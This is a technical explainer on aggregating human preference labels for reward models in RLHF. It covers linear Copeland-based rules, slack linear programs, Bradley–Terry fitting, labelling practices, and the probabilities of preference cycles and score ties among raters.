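3. Take the response with the highest score and check whether any weights meet these requirements and rank it first. If none do, try the response with the next highest score, and so on. The first response to pass the check takes first place.
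4. Keep that place fixed and fill the next one in the same way from the remaining responses. Repeat until every response has a place.

Each check is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The inequality r(X) ≥ r(Y) + 1 requires X to rank above Y. The 1 excludes ties without ruling out any achievable strict ranking, since multiplying all the weights by a large enough number makes any positive gap at least 1. Solving the program either finds suitable weights or shows that none exist. For m responses, the rule requires solving at most about m²/2 programs.

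The score here counts only wins, so when raters split evenly between two responses, neither gets a point. Ge and colleagues allow tied scores to be broken arbitrarily. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a version that instead compares the tied responses' margins of victory, which Copeland scores leave out.

### A cycle in two dimensions

The following three raters have the weights (2, 1), (−1, 2) and (−1, −4).

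| Response | Features | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 4 | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| B | (−1, 1) | −1 | 3 | −3 | 1 |
| C | (−1, −1) | −3 | −1 | 5 | 1 |
| D | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Their rankings are ADBC, BDCA and CDAB. D is the Condorcet winner, and A, B and C form a cycle below it. With unrestricted rewards, D would come first and the other three would tie.

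The linear rule first checks whether D can take first place. The program needs weights that satisfy

- 0 ≥ 2θ₁ + 1 (D above A)
- 0 ≥ −θ₁ + θ₂ + 1 (D above B)
- 0 ≥ −θ₁ − θ₂ + 1 (D above C).

Adding the three inequalities gives 0 ≥ 3, so no weights work. D lies in the middle of the triangle formed by the other three, and a weighted sum is always largest at a corner.

The remaining responses all have a score of 1. If the developer breaks ties alphabetically, the rule tries A next, and the weights (2, 1) rank it first. With the same weights, D then takes second place, B third and C last, so the output is the first rater's ranking, ADBC. If the tie-breaking order is B, C, A, the output is the second rater's ranking, BDCA.

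The cycle affects first place here because D, which has the highest score, can't come first. The tie-breaking order therefore decides which of A, B and C does. LCPO always returns a strict ranking, so its output hides the tie. A, B and C get different rewards, and training will favour A even though two of the three raters prefer D to A.

Ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting does no better. At zero weights, the gradients from the 18 labels sum to zero, so the fit gives all four responses a reward of zero. Fitting to majority labels gives the same result.

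No pair in this example is unanimous. With two features and an odd number of raters, majority preferences can form a cycle only if no pair is unanimous. If all raters prefer X to Y, their weight vectors lie on the same side of a line through the origin. The middle rater, in order of angle, then belongs to the majority on every pair. The majority preferences therefore match that rater's ranking, which is feasible and has no cycle. The unanimity requirement in LCPO can therefore change the result only when there are at least three features.

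### What the rule guarantees

Ge and colleagues prove four properties of LCPO.

- Pareto optimality holds because the rule imposes it directly.
- Pairwise majority consistency holds because, when the majority order is feasible, each response passes its check in turn.
- Majority consistency holds because a response that most raters put first has the top score, and those raters' own rankings show that it can come first.
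- Winner monotonicity means that if a response comes first and a rater then moves it up, it still comes first. Moving it up cannot lower its score or raise anyone else's, and it adds no requirement that would keep it from first place.

Winner monotonicity needs a fixed order for breaking ties. If the developer broke ties at random, a response could win one draw, gain support, and then lose the next one. Condorcet consistency is not on the list, and the example with D shows why no linear rule can guarantee it.

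LCPO and Copeland's original rule both fail separability, the property that if two groups of raters produce the same ranking separately, they also produce it together. In the counterexample, groups of five and three raters rank seven responses, a to g. Response a leads b by 5 points to 4 in the first group and by 6 to 5 in the second, but b leads a by 6 to 5 when the groups merge. Four of the five raters in the first group prefer b to a, but a wins more of its pairwise comparisons there. Responses c, d and e tie on 3 points in both groups, so the two groups' rankings match only if ties are broken in the same order.

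When restricted to feasible rankings, Kemeny's rule is separable and satisfies pairwise majority consistency, but it loses Pareto optimality and majority consistency. If a developer adds Pareto optimality as a requirement, the rule is no longer separable.

The guarantees for LCPO also assume that each rater's ranking is feasible. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that if no weights satisfy all the unanimous preferences, the rule cannot choose even a top response, so it returns nothing. This happens when three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, and every rater likes the middle response best.

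The rule needs only the majority preference for each pair and a list of the unanimous pairs, not complete rankings, and Ge and colleagues suggest estimating these from a sample. Unanimity is harder to estimate, because a pair that is unanimous in the sample stops being a requirement if one rater outside the sample disagrees. Halpern and colleagues report that in linear models, under mild conditions, two comparisons from each rater can be enough to determine the distribution of weights in the population, but one is not. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) also studies how many comparisons each rater must make.

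LCPO determines the order of the rewards but not their sizes. Many weight vectors produce the same ranking with different gaps between rewards, and these gaps control how far training moves the language model. A developer would need another rule to choose among the weight vectors.

### One linear program with slack

In October 2026, Nasipuri and colleagues proposed a method that always returns an answer. They add a separate correction, called slack, to each response's linear reward:

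r(x) = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d + ε(x).

A single linear program finds the reward model's weights. On every required pair, the preferred response should lead by at least η, a small positive number, and slack is the amount by which the lead falls short. The program minimizes the total slack, and any ranking is possible with enough of it. The weights must lie between −1 and 1, since otherwise the program could reduce slack just by making them larger.

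The required pairs are the majority verdicts, except those the method drops to break cycles. It lists the responses from fewest losses to most and drops every verdict in which a lower response beats a higher one. If raters don't split evenly on any pair, this list is the Copeland ranking with its ties broken in some order. In a cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the list ABC drops one verdict and the list ACB drops two, so the number of majority verdicts kept depends on the tie-breaking order. The method never drops a unanimous verdict, because the preferred response always has more wins.

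The reward with slack satisfies Pareto optimality, pairwise majority consistency, majority consistency and Condorcet consistency. But slack exists only for responses in the data, so a new response must be scored by the weights alone, which may rank responses poorly. Suppose four responses have the single feature values −3, −2, −1 and 60, and one rater ranks them, from best to worst, −1, −2, 60, −3. Minimizing the slack gives a negative weight, which reverses four of the six pairs, while a positive weight would reverse only two.

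A second program therefore adds a penalty for each required pair on which the weights alone give a lead smaller than η. On the four responses, its solution has the positive weight but uses more slack.

Nasipuri and colleagues tested the programs on data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind project on group deliberation. For each of 2,710 questions, five people ranked four statements written by a language model. The tests pooled up to 500 questions, or 2,000 statements, but compared statements only within the same question. A text-embedding model supplied 768 features, which some runs compressed to fewer. The table gives the percentage of required verdicts that the weights alone reverse, for the second program and for a linear Bradley–Terry fit.

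| Questions | Features | All verdicts, program | All verdicts, Bradley–Terry | Unanimous, program | Unanimous, Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 768 | 1.39 | 17.51 | 0.44 | 2.24 |
| 500 | 500 | 13.31 | 20.50 | 5.07 | 3.34 |
| 500 | 250 | 20.60 | 23.91 | 8.04 | 6.29 |
| 500 | 150 | 23.48 | 25.71 | 9.26 | 8.34 |
| 100 | 100 | 14.51 | 23.37 | 5.91 | 5.70 |
| 100 | 25 | 27.95 | 31.30 | 13.69 | 14.93 |

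With all 768 features, the program is far ahead. Its lead shrinks as the features become fewer relative to the number of statements, and in four of these six runs the Bradley–Terry fit reverses fewer unanimous preferences. The comparison also favours the program because it directly optimises the verdicts that the table counts, whereas Bradley–Terry fitting matches the share of raters on each side and puts less weight on getting a 3–2 split right. Measuring the percentages on the same comparisons used for fitting favours the program too, and doesn't show which reward would do better on new statements.

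On synthetic data, 11 simulated raters ranked 50 responses, each with 25 features. Their rankings varied around a common reference ranking, with levels of disagreement ranging from none to complete disorder. The second program had the fewest violations at every level, and its advantage over Bradley–Terry fitting grew as the raters disagreed more.

Extra features reduce these violations, but they can't make a reward model fit a preference cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One comes from features that miss differences raters see between responses, and it shrinks as features are added. The other comes from preferences that no reward can reproduce, and it can grow as features are added, because separating responses can expose a cycle among them. In experiments on joke ratings,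 sushi preferences and comparisons of chatbot answers, the total avoidable loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

### Changing the data instead of the rule

In a November 2026 revision of their paper, Hollender and Kraiczy keep ordinary loss-based fitting and ask what would restore Pareto optimality. They prove that the failure persists even with more flexible rewards, specifically polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitably bounded parameters.

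Fitting a linear reward can satisfy Pareto optimality if the data are better balanced. It does so for a wide class of convex losses, including Bradley–Terry, when the differences between compared responses are spread evenly over all directions and have the same length, provided at least two raters' weights point in different directions. For fitted weights of a given length, each rater's loss then depends only on the angle between the fitted weights and that rater's own. If the fitted weights contradict a unanimous preference, turning them towards agreement with it reduces their angle to every rater's weights, which lowers every rater's loss. Both conditions on the differences matter. With evenly spread directions but unequal lengths, Bradley–Terry fitting can violate Pareto optimality.

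Pairwise majority consistency fails even with this ideal data. The four-response example, though far from ideal, behaves similarly. Rescaling all six differences to length 1 moves the fitted weights to about (0.40, 1.04) and changes the ranking to ADCB. D is now above C, as all three raters want, but B has fallen to last, even though two of the three prefer it to both C and D.

Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that pairwise majority consistency is desirable here. If each rater has one of two sets of weights, the axiom makes the reward jump from one set to the other as one group's share of the raters passes one half, and a developer may prefer a compromise. They also argue that Pareto optimality matters most when the "raters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, since a large group of people will rarely be unanimous about anything. They prove theorems but don't count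 violations on real data, so their results can't be compared with the counts from the Habermas Machine.

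## Four to nine responses with one rater per pair

A Copeland ranking needs a verdict on every pair of responses to a prompt. The best-known way to collect these verdicts comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT language models. OpenAI reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that raters ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Four responses make 6 pairs and nine make 36, and OpenAI trained the reward model on all the pairs.

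OpenAI used rankings to speed up labeling, since one ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise labels. But labels from the same ranking are closely related. When OpenAI shuffled the labels from all of the roughly 33,000 prompts together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, fitting the training labels at the expense of new cases. OpenAI therefore processed all the pairs from a prompt as one unit and averaged their loss. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that averaging keeps prompts with many responses from dominating the fit.

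### One ranking or separate judgements

If one person ranks all the responses to a prompt, the labels follow that ranking and cannot contain a cycle. Cycles can occur when different people judge the pairs, even if each rater makes only one choice. For example, one rater may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A.

A single rater who judges the pairs one at a time can also produce a cycle by being inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged some pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in only 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but it suggests that a single judgement is quite noisy.

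Xiao and colleagues assume that exactly one rater judges each pair, and that different raters may judge different pairs. They cite the InstructGPT scheme of four to nine responses and say they know of no requirement that one rater rank the whole set. However, the screenshots in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* show a rater marking each response from 1 to 7 and then sorting all of them into ranks, so labels collected this way contain no cycles.

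These rankings can still contain score ties. OpenAI encouraged raters to give two responses the same rank if they seemed about equally good, and dropped such pairs from training. Two responses with the same rank beat the same rivals, so they have equal Copeland scores, and the tie reflects the rater's judgment.

With one rater per pair, ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting is the same as Copeland RLHF, so it ranks a Condorcet winner first whenever the labels contain one. Xiao and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why training on human feedback works well in practice. They also show that Pareto optimality fails. It requires the reward to agree with every unanimous verdict, but with one rater per pair every verdict is unanimous, and no reward can agree with verdicts that form a cycle.

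### Labelling since 2022

Recent research data sets vary in how many raters judge each pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, in which four people judged each pair, but keeps only one of the four judgements for training "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". MultiPref has about two pairs per prompt, and a cycle needs at least three. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses one data set with three to five raters per pair and another in which most pairs have a single rater. In *TaP* (2025), at least five language models judge each pair independently, so cycles are possible if a prompt has three or more responses.

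*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) notes that a language model often writes a new pair of responses for each comparison, so each response appears in only one. Labels collected this way cannot form a cycle, but they don't give a Copeland ranking either, because raters never compare most of the pairs.

None of these works describes how the developers of today's leading commercial models assign pairs to raters, so the tie rates below apply to a plausible labelling scheme that no particular developer is known to use.

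### When every pair is a coin flip

If raters choose at random and a different rater judges each pair, every pair is a fair coin flip, so every possible majority tournament is equally likely. Malinovsky and Moon give the exact chance of a sole leader in this case. The table adds the chance of a Condorcet winner and the chance of a score tie anywhere in the ranking.

| Responses | Pairs | Sole leader | Top tie | Condorcet winner | Tie anywhere |
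|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 58.6% | 41.4% | 31.3% | 88.3% |
| 6 | 15 | 62.7% | 37.3% | 18.8% | 97.8% |
| 7 | 21 | 58.1% | 41.9% | 10.9% | 99.8% |
| 8 | 28 | 59.7% | 40.3% | 6.3% | 99.98% |
| 9 | 36 | 61.3% | 38.7% | 3.5% | 99.999% |

The last two columns are easy to derive. A given response wins all n − 1 of its coin flips with probability 1/2^(n − 1). At most one response can do so, which makes the chance of a Condorcet winner n/2^(n − 1). For ties, there are 2^(n(n − 1)/2) possible tournaments, and exactly n! of them have no tie, one for each way of ranking the responses. The chance of a tie somewhere is therefore

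1 − n!/2^(n(n − 1)/2).

With four responses, 24 of the 64 tournaments have no tie. With nine, only about 5 in a million do.

With four to nine responses, first place is tied on 37 to 50 per cent of prompts. These ties are accurate, because the raters see no difference between the responses. The other prompts are a bigger problem, because one response leads alone purely by luck and training will favour it. With nine responses, only about one in 17 of these sole leaders has beaten all the others.

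If one rater with no preference among the n responses had to rank them all without equal ranks, the scores would run from n − 1 down to 0 in a random order, with no ties. A low tie rate is therefore not evidence that the labels contain information about quality.

### Why a sole leader becomes likely only slowly

Richard Epstein wrote in a 1967 book on gambling that the chance of a sole leader approaches 1 as the number of players grows, but he gave no proof. Malinovsky and Moon proved it and corrected his figure for eight players from 0.634 to 0.597.

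In a coin-flip tournament with n responses, the average score is (n − 1)/2 and the standard deviation is √(n − 1)/2. As n grows, the scores spread over more whole numbers, and only a few responses score near the top of the range. The gap between the two highest scores averages less than 2 points with 100 responses and about 12 points with 10,000. As this gap widens, a tie for the highest score becomes less likely.

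The proof uses the same idea. Malinovsky and Moon choose a threshold that the highest score almost certainly exceeds, then count the pairs of responses with equal scores above it. The expected number of such pairs shrinks roughly as 1/√n, multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with log n.

The convergence is too slow to matter for ordinary labelling. In their simulations, the chance of a sole leader, with no tie for the top score, is 0.69 with 30 responses, 0.78 with 100 and 0.90 with 1,000. With few responses, the chance does not rise steadily, and it drops between six and seven responses.

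*More on Round-Robin Tournament Models with a Unique Maximum Score* (Malinovsky, 2024) proves the same limit for contests that can end in an even split, with half a point each. *Distinct Extreme Scores in Random Round-Robin Tournaments* (Malinovsky, 2026) extends the result to the highest k scores, which are all different with probability approaching one as long as k grows more slowly than the fourth root of n/log n. That root is only about 6 when n is 10,000, so the theorem covers a very small part of the ranking.

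### When one response is better than another

Raters usually have some preference. Suppose they follow a Bradley–Terry model in which a rater has a 60 per cent chance of preferring A to B and the same chance of preferring B to C. The odds for each of these pairs are 1.5 to 1, so the odds for A over C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or a 69.2 per cent chance.

With one rater per pair, there are two ways to get a cycle:

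- A beats B, B beats C and C beats A: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.308 = 0.111
- B beats A, C beats B and A beats C: 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.692 = 0.111

Together they make 22 per cent, hardly less than the 25 per cent for coin flips. The two directions are equally likely for any Bradley–Terry rewards. If a, b and c are the exponentials of the three rewards, each direction has probability

abc / ((a + b)(b + c)(c + a)).

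Since a + b is at least 2√(ab), and likewise for the other two sums, the denominator is at least 8abc. Each direction of the cycle therefore has a probability of at most 1/8, so three responses form a cycle at most a quarter of the time, and they reach that limit only when all three rewards are equal. The rate falls slowly as the gaps between rewards grow. If each response beats the one ranked just below it 70 per cent of the time, the rate is 15 per cent, and at 80 per cent it is 8 per cent.

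In the next table, a majority vote settles each pair. Every pair has its own independent group of raters, and neighbours again split 60:40.

| Raters per pair | A beats B (same for B over C) | A beats C | Cycle | Correct order, ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 69.2% | 22.2% | 24.9% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 82.7% | 16.4% | 38.5% |
| 25 | 84.6% | 97.8% | 3.9% | 70.1% |

With five raters, the arithmetic for a cycle is 0.683 × 0.683 × 0.173 + 0.317 × 0.317 × 0.827 = 0.164. Five raters help so little because the majority of five still picks the worse neighbour almost a third of the time. With 25, the same sum is 0.846 × 0.846 × 0.022 + 0.154 × 0.154 × 0.978 = 0.039. If the raters are truly indifferent, adding more doesn't help at all, because the majority of an odd number of fair coins is itself a fair coin. (Cycles are much rarer when each rater ranks the whole set.)

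The last column shows that noisy labels can also produce a wrong order without a tie. With one rater per pair, the three labels form a cycle 22 per cent of the time and a consistent but wrong order 53 per cent of the time. When the order is consistent, the Copeland scores all differ, so we can't detect the error from the scores.

The example can be extended to four responses, the low end of OpenAI's range, with the same spacing. With one rater per pair, the best response beats all three others with probability 0.6 × 0.692 × 0.771 = 0.32, and one of the other three beats all its rivals 27 per cent of the time. First place is tied in the remaining 41 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for coin flips. A tie occurs somewhere in the ranking 53 per cent of the time, compared with 62.5 per cent for coin flips.

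These figures weaken Xiao and colleagues' explanation of why ordinary fitting succeeds. Their result concerns only the Condorcet winner in the labels. In this example, the labels have a Condorcet winner 59 per cent of the time, and in nearly half of those cases it is not the response that most raters would prefer.

The agreement rate for InstructGPT gives some idea of how far real raters are from choosing at random. Two raters who trained the model agreed 72.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random choices. If opinion were split equally strongly on every pair, that rate would imply a split of about 84:16. With one rater per pair, three responses whose pairs all had that split, in favour of the same ranking, would form a cycle about 14 per cent of the time. But the same agreement rate would arise if raters were unanimous on 45 per cent of pairs and evenly split on the rest,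 so we can't tell from the average how often three evenly matched responses occur together.

Having few raters can also hide a real cycle. If a population is split equally between the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. When one randomly chosen person judges each pair, the labels form a cycle with probability (2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 1/3. The probability rises to 50 per cent with five people per pair and 88 per cent with 25. With one rater per pair, the presence or absence of a cycle in the labels for a single prompt is therefore only weak evidence about whether the population has one.

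### Near-duplicate responses

Evenly matched responses are common because a language model often gives similar responses to the same prompt. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They measured similarity using text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The average similarity between one model's responses to one prompt was above 0.8 for 79 per cent of model-prompt combinations. Random pairs of responses from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

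Using several models does not remove the repetition. Responses from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models mostly produced variations on "time is a river", and a smaller group of responses described time as a weaver. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Halpern and colleagues explain that a model tends to concentrate its probability on a few answers, each of which can be worded in many ways. A developer can merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to detect.

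One wrong number can make an otherwise identical answer much worse, so raters may still prefer one of two similarly worded responses. But when two responses differ only in phrasing, raters have little reason to prefer either one, and their choices move towards 50:50. Three such responses with one rater per pair form a cycle about a quarter of the time. A tie among them does little harm, since any of the three would do. Jiang and colleagues criticise current reward models for giving different scores to responses that people rate about equally.

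A near-copy does more harm when it changes the other responses' scores. In a cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each response has one point. Suppose we add C′, a copy of C, and the raters split evenly between C and C′.

| Response | Beats | Even split with | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | – | 1 |
| B | C, C′ | – | 2 |
| C | A | C′ | 1.5 |
| C′ | A | C | 1.5 |

B now leads alone, although nobody's opinion of A, B or C has changed. B gains a point because it beats both C and the copy of C. Copying A would instead make C the sole leader, and copying B would make A the sole leader, so the result depends on which response the language model happened to repeat.

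With one rater per pair and no option to answer "equal", one copy has to beat the other, and the winner shares first place with B, as in the earlier example with a paraphrase of C. Adding more copies cannot put a version of C ahead of B. If there are k versions of C, B has k points, and the most successful version has at most k, from its win over A and up to k − 1 wins over the other versions.

Procaccia and colleagues tested how near-copies affect ordinary fitting by using a language model to write descriptions of Paris and simulate three kinds of rater, who valued food, art and romance to different degrees. Descriptions about romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but descriptions about art did after the researchers added near-copies. The example is synthetic, and the researchers draw no conclusion from it about how common the problem is.

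To fix this, they weight each response by how different it is from the rest. A response's weight is the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the data, so two near-copies split one share between them. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. In the Paris example, this kept the average rewards for the three topics roughly the same after the copies were added.

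The method restores the original tie in the cycle with the copied response. A and B have weights of 1/3 each, and C and C′ have weights of 1/6 each. A response's weighted score is the total weight of the responses it beats, plus half the weight of those it ties with, including itself. A scores 1/3 + 1/6, B scores 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6, and C and C′ each score 1/3 + 1/12 + 1/12, so all four scores are 1/2.

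However, the general guarantee does not extend to majority labels. It assumes that near-copies receive nearly the same support against every rival and the data contain enough comparisons to measure that support. If 51 per cent of raters prefer C to A and 49 per cent prefer its near-copy C′ to A, the two copies have almost equal support but opposite majority labels against A. With only one rater per pair, the labels can differ even when the support is identical.

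## Many raters whose rankings are close to random

When a different rater judges each pair, indifferent raters produce a cycle among three responses a quarter of the time. Cycles are much less common when every rater ranks all the responses, because no single ranking contains a cycle. The usual model of such a panel is impartial culture, in which each rater independently draws one of the n! possible rankings of n responses, all equally likely. Raters in this model share no preferences, so the model suits a set of paraphrases better than a set of answers that differ in quality.

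### Three responses

If three raters each rank three responses at random, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely combinations of rankings. Suppose the majorities form the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A. At least two raters must agree with each of these three preferences, which makes at least six agreements in total. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences, so each rater must agree with exactly two. Only the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB do this, and each disagrees with a different preference. At most one rater can disagree with each preference, so the three raters must each hold a different one of these rankings, which can happen in 3! = 6 ways. The opposite cycle can also happen in 6 ways, so the chance of a cycle is 12/216 = 1/18, or 5.6 per cent.

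Larger panels of indifferent raters produce slightly more cycles. The rate is 6.9 per cent with five raters and 7.5 with seven, and it approaches 8.8 per cent as the panel grows. Georges-Théodule Guilbaud first calculated this limit in 1952, as Harrison-Trainor (2020), in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, notes. Its exact value is

1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3) = 0.0877.

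The first term, 25 per cent, is the probability of a cycle if the three pairwise results were independent coin flips. In a large panel, the margins of A over B, B over C and C over A follow a joint normal distribution, and a cycle occurs when all three have the same sign.

The second term arises because a rater's pairwise preferences all come from one ranking, so they are not independent. Three rankings put A above B (ABC, ACB and CAB), and only ABC also puts B above C. A rater who agrees with one preference in the cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) therefore agrees with the next only a third of the time. This gives each pair of margins a correlation of −1/3, which makes it less likely that all three have the same sign.

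Liu and colleagues report a cycle rate of about 6 per cent for three responses, but they use a different model. They randomly draw the share of a population that holds each of the six rankings, and count how often those shares produce a cycle. Most populations drawn this way favour some rankings over others, whereas impartial culture describes a sample from a population in which all rankings are equally common.

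### Four or more responses

The table gives the percentage of prompts with no Condorcet winner under impartial culture, using the probabilities that Harrison-Trainor collects. The last row gives the percentage when a separate coin flip decides each pair.

| Raters | 3 responses | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6 | 11.1 | 16.0 | 20.2 | 23.9 | 27.1 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 13.9 | 20.0 | 25.1 | 29.6 | 33.4 |
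| 7 | 7.5 | 15.0 | 21.5 | 27.1 | 31.8 | 35.9 |
| Large-panel limit | 8.8 | 17.5 | 25.1 | 31.5 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Coin flips | 25.0 | 50.0 | 68.8 | 81.3 | 89.1 | 93.8 |

For whole-ranking panels, the figures rise along every row and down every column. Jerry Kelly conjectured in 1974 that this always happens, and Kim and Shin proved it for odd numbers of raters in *Kelly's Conjectures on Condorcet Winner Probabilities for Odd Electorates* (October 2026). Adding two indifferent raters always makes a Condorcet winner less likely, and so does adding a response if there are at least three raters. So with three responses, every odd panel of three or more raters has a cycle rate between 5.6 and 8.8 per cent.

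For any odd panel, the chance of having no Condorcet winner is exactly twice as high with four responses as with three. Let c be the chance that three responses form a cycle. Four responses contain four triples, so the expected number of cyclic triples is 4c. The score patterns 3-1-1-1 and 2-2-2-0 each contain one cyclic triple, and 2-2-1-1 contains two. The first two patterns are equally likely, because reversing every ranking turns one into the other. The expected number is therefore twice the combined chance of 2-2-2-0 and 2-2-1-1, the two patterns without a Condorcet winner, so their combined chance is 2c.

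Ties anywhere in the ranking, including those below a Condorcet winner, are more common than ties at the top. With three raters and four responses, the rates are 17.0 per cent and 11.1 per cent respectively. The next table gives the limits for large odd panels, derived from Harrison-Trainor's probabilities for each score pattern.

| Responses | Top tie, whole rankings | Top tie, coin flips | Tie anywhere, whole rankings | Tie anywhere, coin flips |
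|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.8% | 25.0% | 8.8% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 17.5% | 50.0% | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 21.7% | 41.4% | 47.3% | 88.3% |

Harrison-Trainor shows that the more cyclic a set of majority margins is, the less likely random rankings are to produce it. With four responses and a large panel, any particular cycle-free order, such as ABCD, has a 3.1 per cent chance of being the majority order. A particular tournament with the scores 2-2-1-1 has a 0.4 per cent chance of occurring. If a separate coin flip decided each pairwise majority, both chances would be 1.6 per cent.

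### As the number of responses grows

Liu and colleagues prove that, under impartial culture with at least three raters, the chance of a cycle among n responses is at least

1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that depend on neither the responses nor the raters. Since a reward can match all the majority verdicts only if they contain no cycle, the chance that such a reward exists shrinks exponentially as responses are added.

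For a panel with an odd number of raters, we can bound the chance of a cycle from below by dividing the responses into separate groups of three. In a random ranking, the order within one group is independent of the order within another. Each group forms a cycle with probability at least 1/18, so the chance that none does is at most 17/18 raised to the number of groups. The chance of a cycle is therefore at least about 44 per cent for 30 responses and 85 per cent for 100. The true rates are much higher, because this bound leaves out every triple that spans more than one group. In a large panel, five responses already contain a cycle 47 per cent of the time.

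A Condorcet winner also becomes rare as the number of responses, n, grows, but more slowly. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner among a large number of alternatives* (Sauermann, 2022) shows that with a fixed odd number of raters, 2k − 1, the chance of a Condorcet winner is approximately a constant times n^(−(k − 1)/k). For three raters, this is about 2.78/√n, as Robert May had shown in 1971, or roughly 28 per cent for 100 responses and 9 per cent for 1,000. The chance falls as n^(−2/3) for five raters and as n^(−3/4) for seven.

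The exponent comes from how near the top of each ranking a winner must be. Suppose three raters place fractions x, y and z of the other responses above a response A. A random rival beats A if at least two raters place it above A, which has probability of about xy + xz + yz when the fractions are small. For A to have a good chance of beating all n − 1 rivals, this probability must be no more than about 1/n, so the three fractions must typically be around 1/√n. The chance that all three raters place A this high is about (1/√n)³. Any of the n responses could be the winner, so the chance that some response beats every rival is about n × (1/√n)³ = 1/√n. Kim and Shin start from an exact version of this calculation, which averages A's chance of beating every rival over all its possible placings.

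Even a very large panel is unlikely to produce a Condorcet winner among many responses if the raters rank them at random. *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner for uniformly random and independent voter preferences* (Pittel, 2025) shows that as the number of responses, n, grows, the chance of a Condorcet winner tends to zero nearly as fast as 1/n, even when the number of raters is far above n⁴.

Sauermann proves that a Condorcet winner is least likely when each rater picks at random from the n rotations of one order, such as ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, rather than from all possible orders, as under impartial culture. Three raters choosing from the three rotations of ABC form a cycle whenever they pick three different ones. This happens 6 times in 27, or 22 per cent of the time, which is four times the rate under impartial culture. For a fixed number of responses, the chance of a winner falls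 exponentially as raters are added, because the population itself has a cycle and a larger panel reproduces it more reliably. These rotations disprove William Gehrlein's claim that evenly balanced preferences give the lowest chance of a winner.

Sauermann expects real choices to do much better than either model, since some options are usually better than others and most people's rankings will reflect that.

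### Copeland ties that more raters do not remove

The large-panel figures above imply that ties for the top Copeland score don't disappear as more raters who rank at random are added. Xia (2020), in *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?*, proves this for any fixed number of responses, three or more. Xia also shows that under impartial culture, the chance of a tie for first place in the Borda ranking is either zero or of the order of 1/√m, where m is the number of raters. When the chance isn't zero, quadrupling the panel roughly halves it.

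The difference comes from how many values each score can take. A Borda score depends on the total support for a response, and the typical gap between two such totals grows as √m, so exact ties become less likely as m increases. Copeland scores for four responses are whole numbers from 0 to 3 if no pair splits evenly, however many raters there are.

Xia's theorem also separates ties by how many responses share first place. As the panel grows, the chance of a tie for first among k of the n responses stays above a positive constant if k is odd or at most n − 2. The exceptions are ties where k is even and equals n or n − 1. These ties are impossible in odd panels, because every score is a whole number. Four responses' scores add up to six, so they cannot all be equal whole numbers. Two of three responses cannot tie for first above the third, because the three scores add up to only three.

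A panel with an even number of raters can produce such ties only if it splits evenly on some pairs, so the ties become rarer as the panel grows. If an even split gives each response half a point, their chance is on the order of m^(−k/4). Two responses share first place above a third only if both beat it and the panel splits evenly between them, and the chance of that even split is about 1/√m. For four responses to have 1.5 points each, every response needs at least one half-point, so the panel must split evenly on at least two pairs, which has a chance of about 1/m.

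These results describe raters who rank at random. In Xia's sample of real rankings, ties for first place were rare under both rules.

### Panels with an even number of raters

Even splits matter more in small panels. If four indifferent raters compare two responses, 6 of the 16 possible sets of votes divide two against two, so the chance of an even split is 37.5 per cent. The chance is 50 per cent for two raters, 24.6 per cent for ten and 8 per cent for a hundred.

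Four raters who rank three responses can never form a cycle. Each majority in a cycle would need three of the four votes, or nine votes across the three pairs, but each ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities, which gives at most eight. But ties are far more common than with three raters. Of the 1,296 possible combinations of rankings, 90 split every pair evenly, which ties all three responses. In another 234, two responses each beat the third and split evenly with each other. The top score is therefore tied in 324 combinations, exactly 25 per cent. In a further 234, two responses tie for last place, so 43 per cent of combinations have a tie somewhere in the ranking. With three raters, who cost less, both rates are 5.6 per cent.

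A study that reports only cycles would therefore record none for these four raters and miss every tie. A high tie rate in a panel with an even number of raters is also weak evidence about whether majority preferences form cycles.

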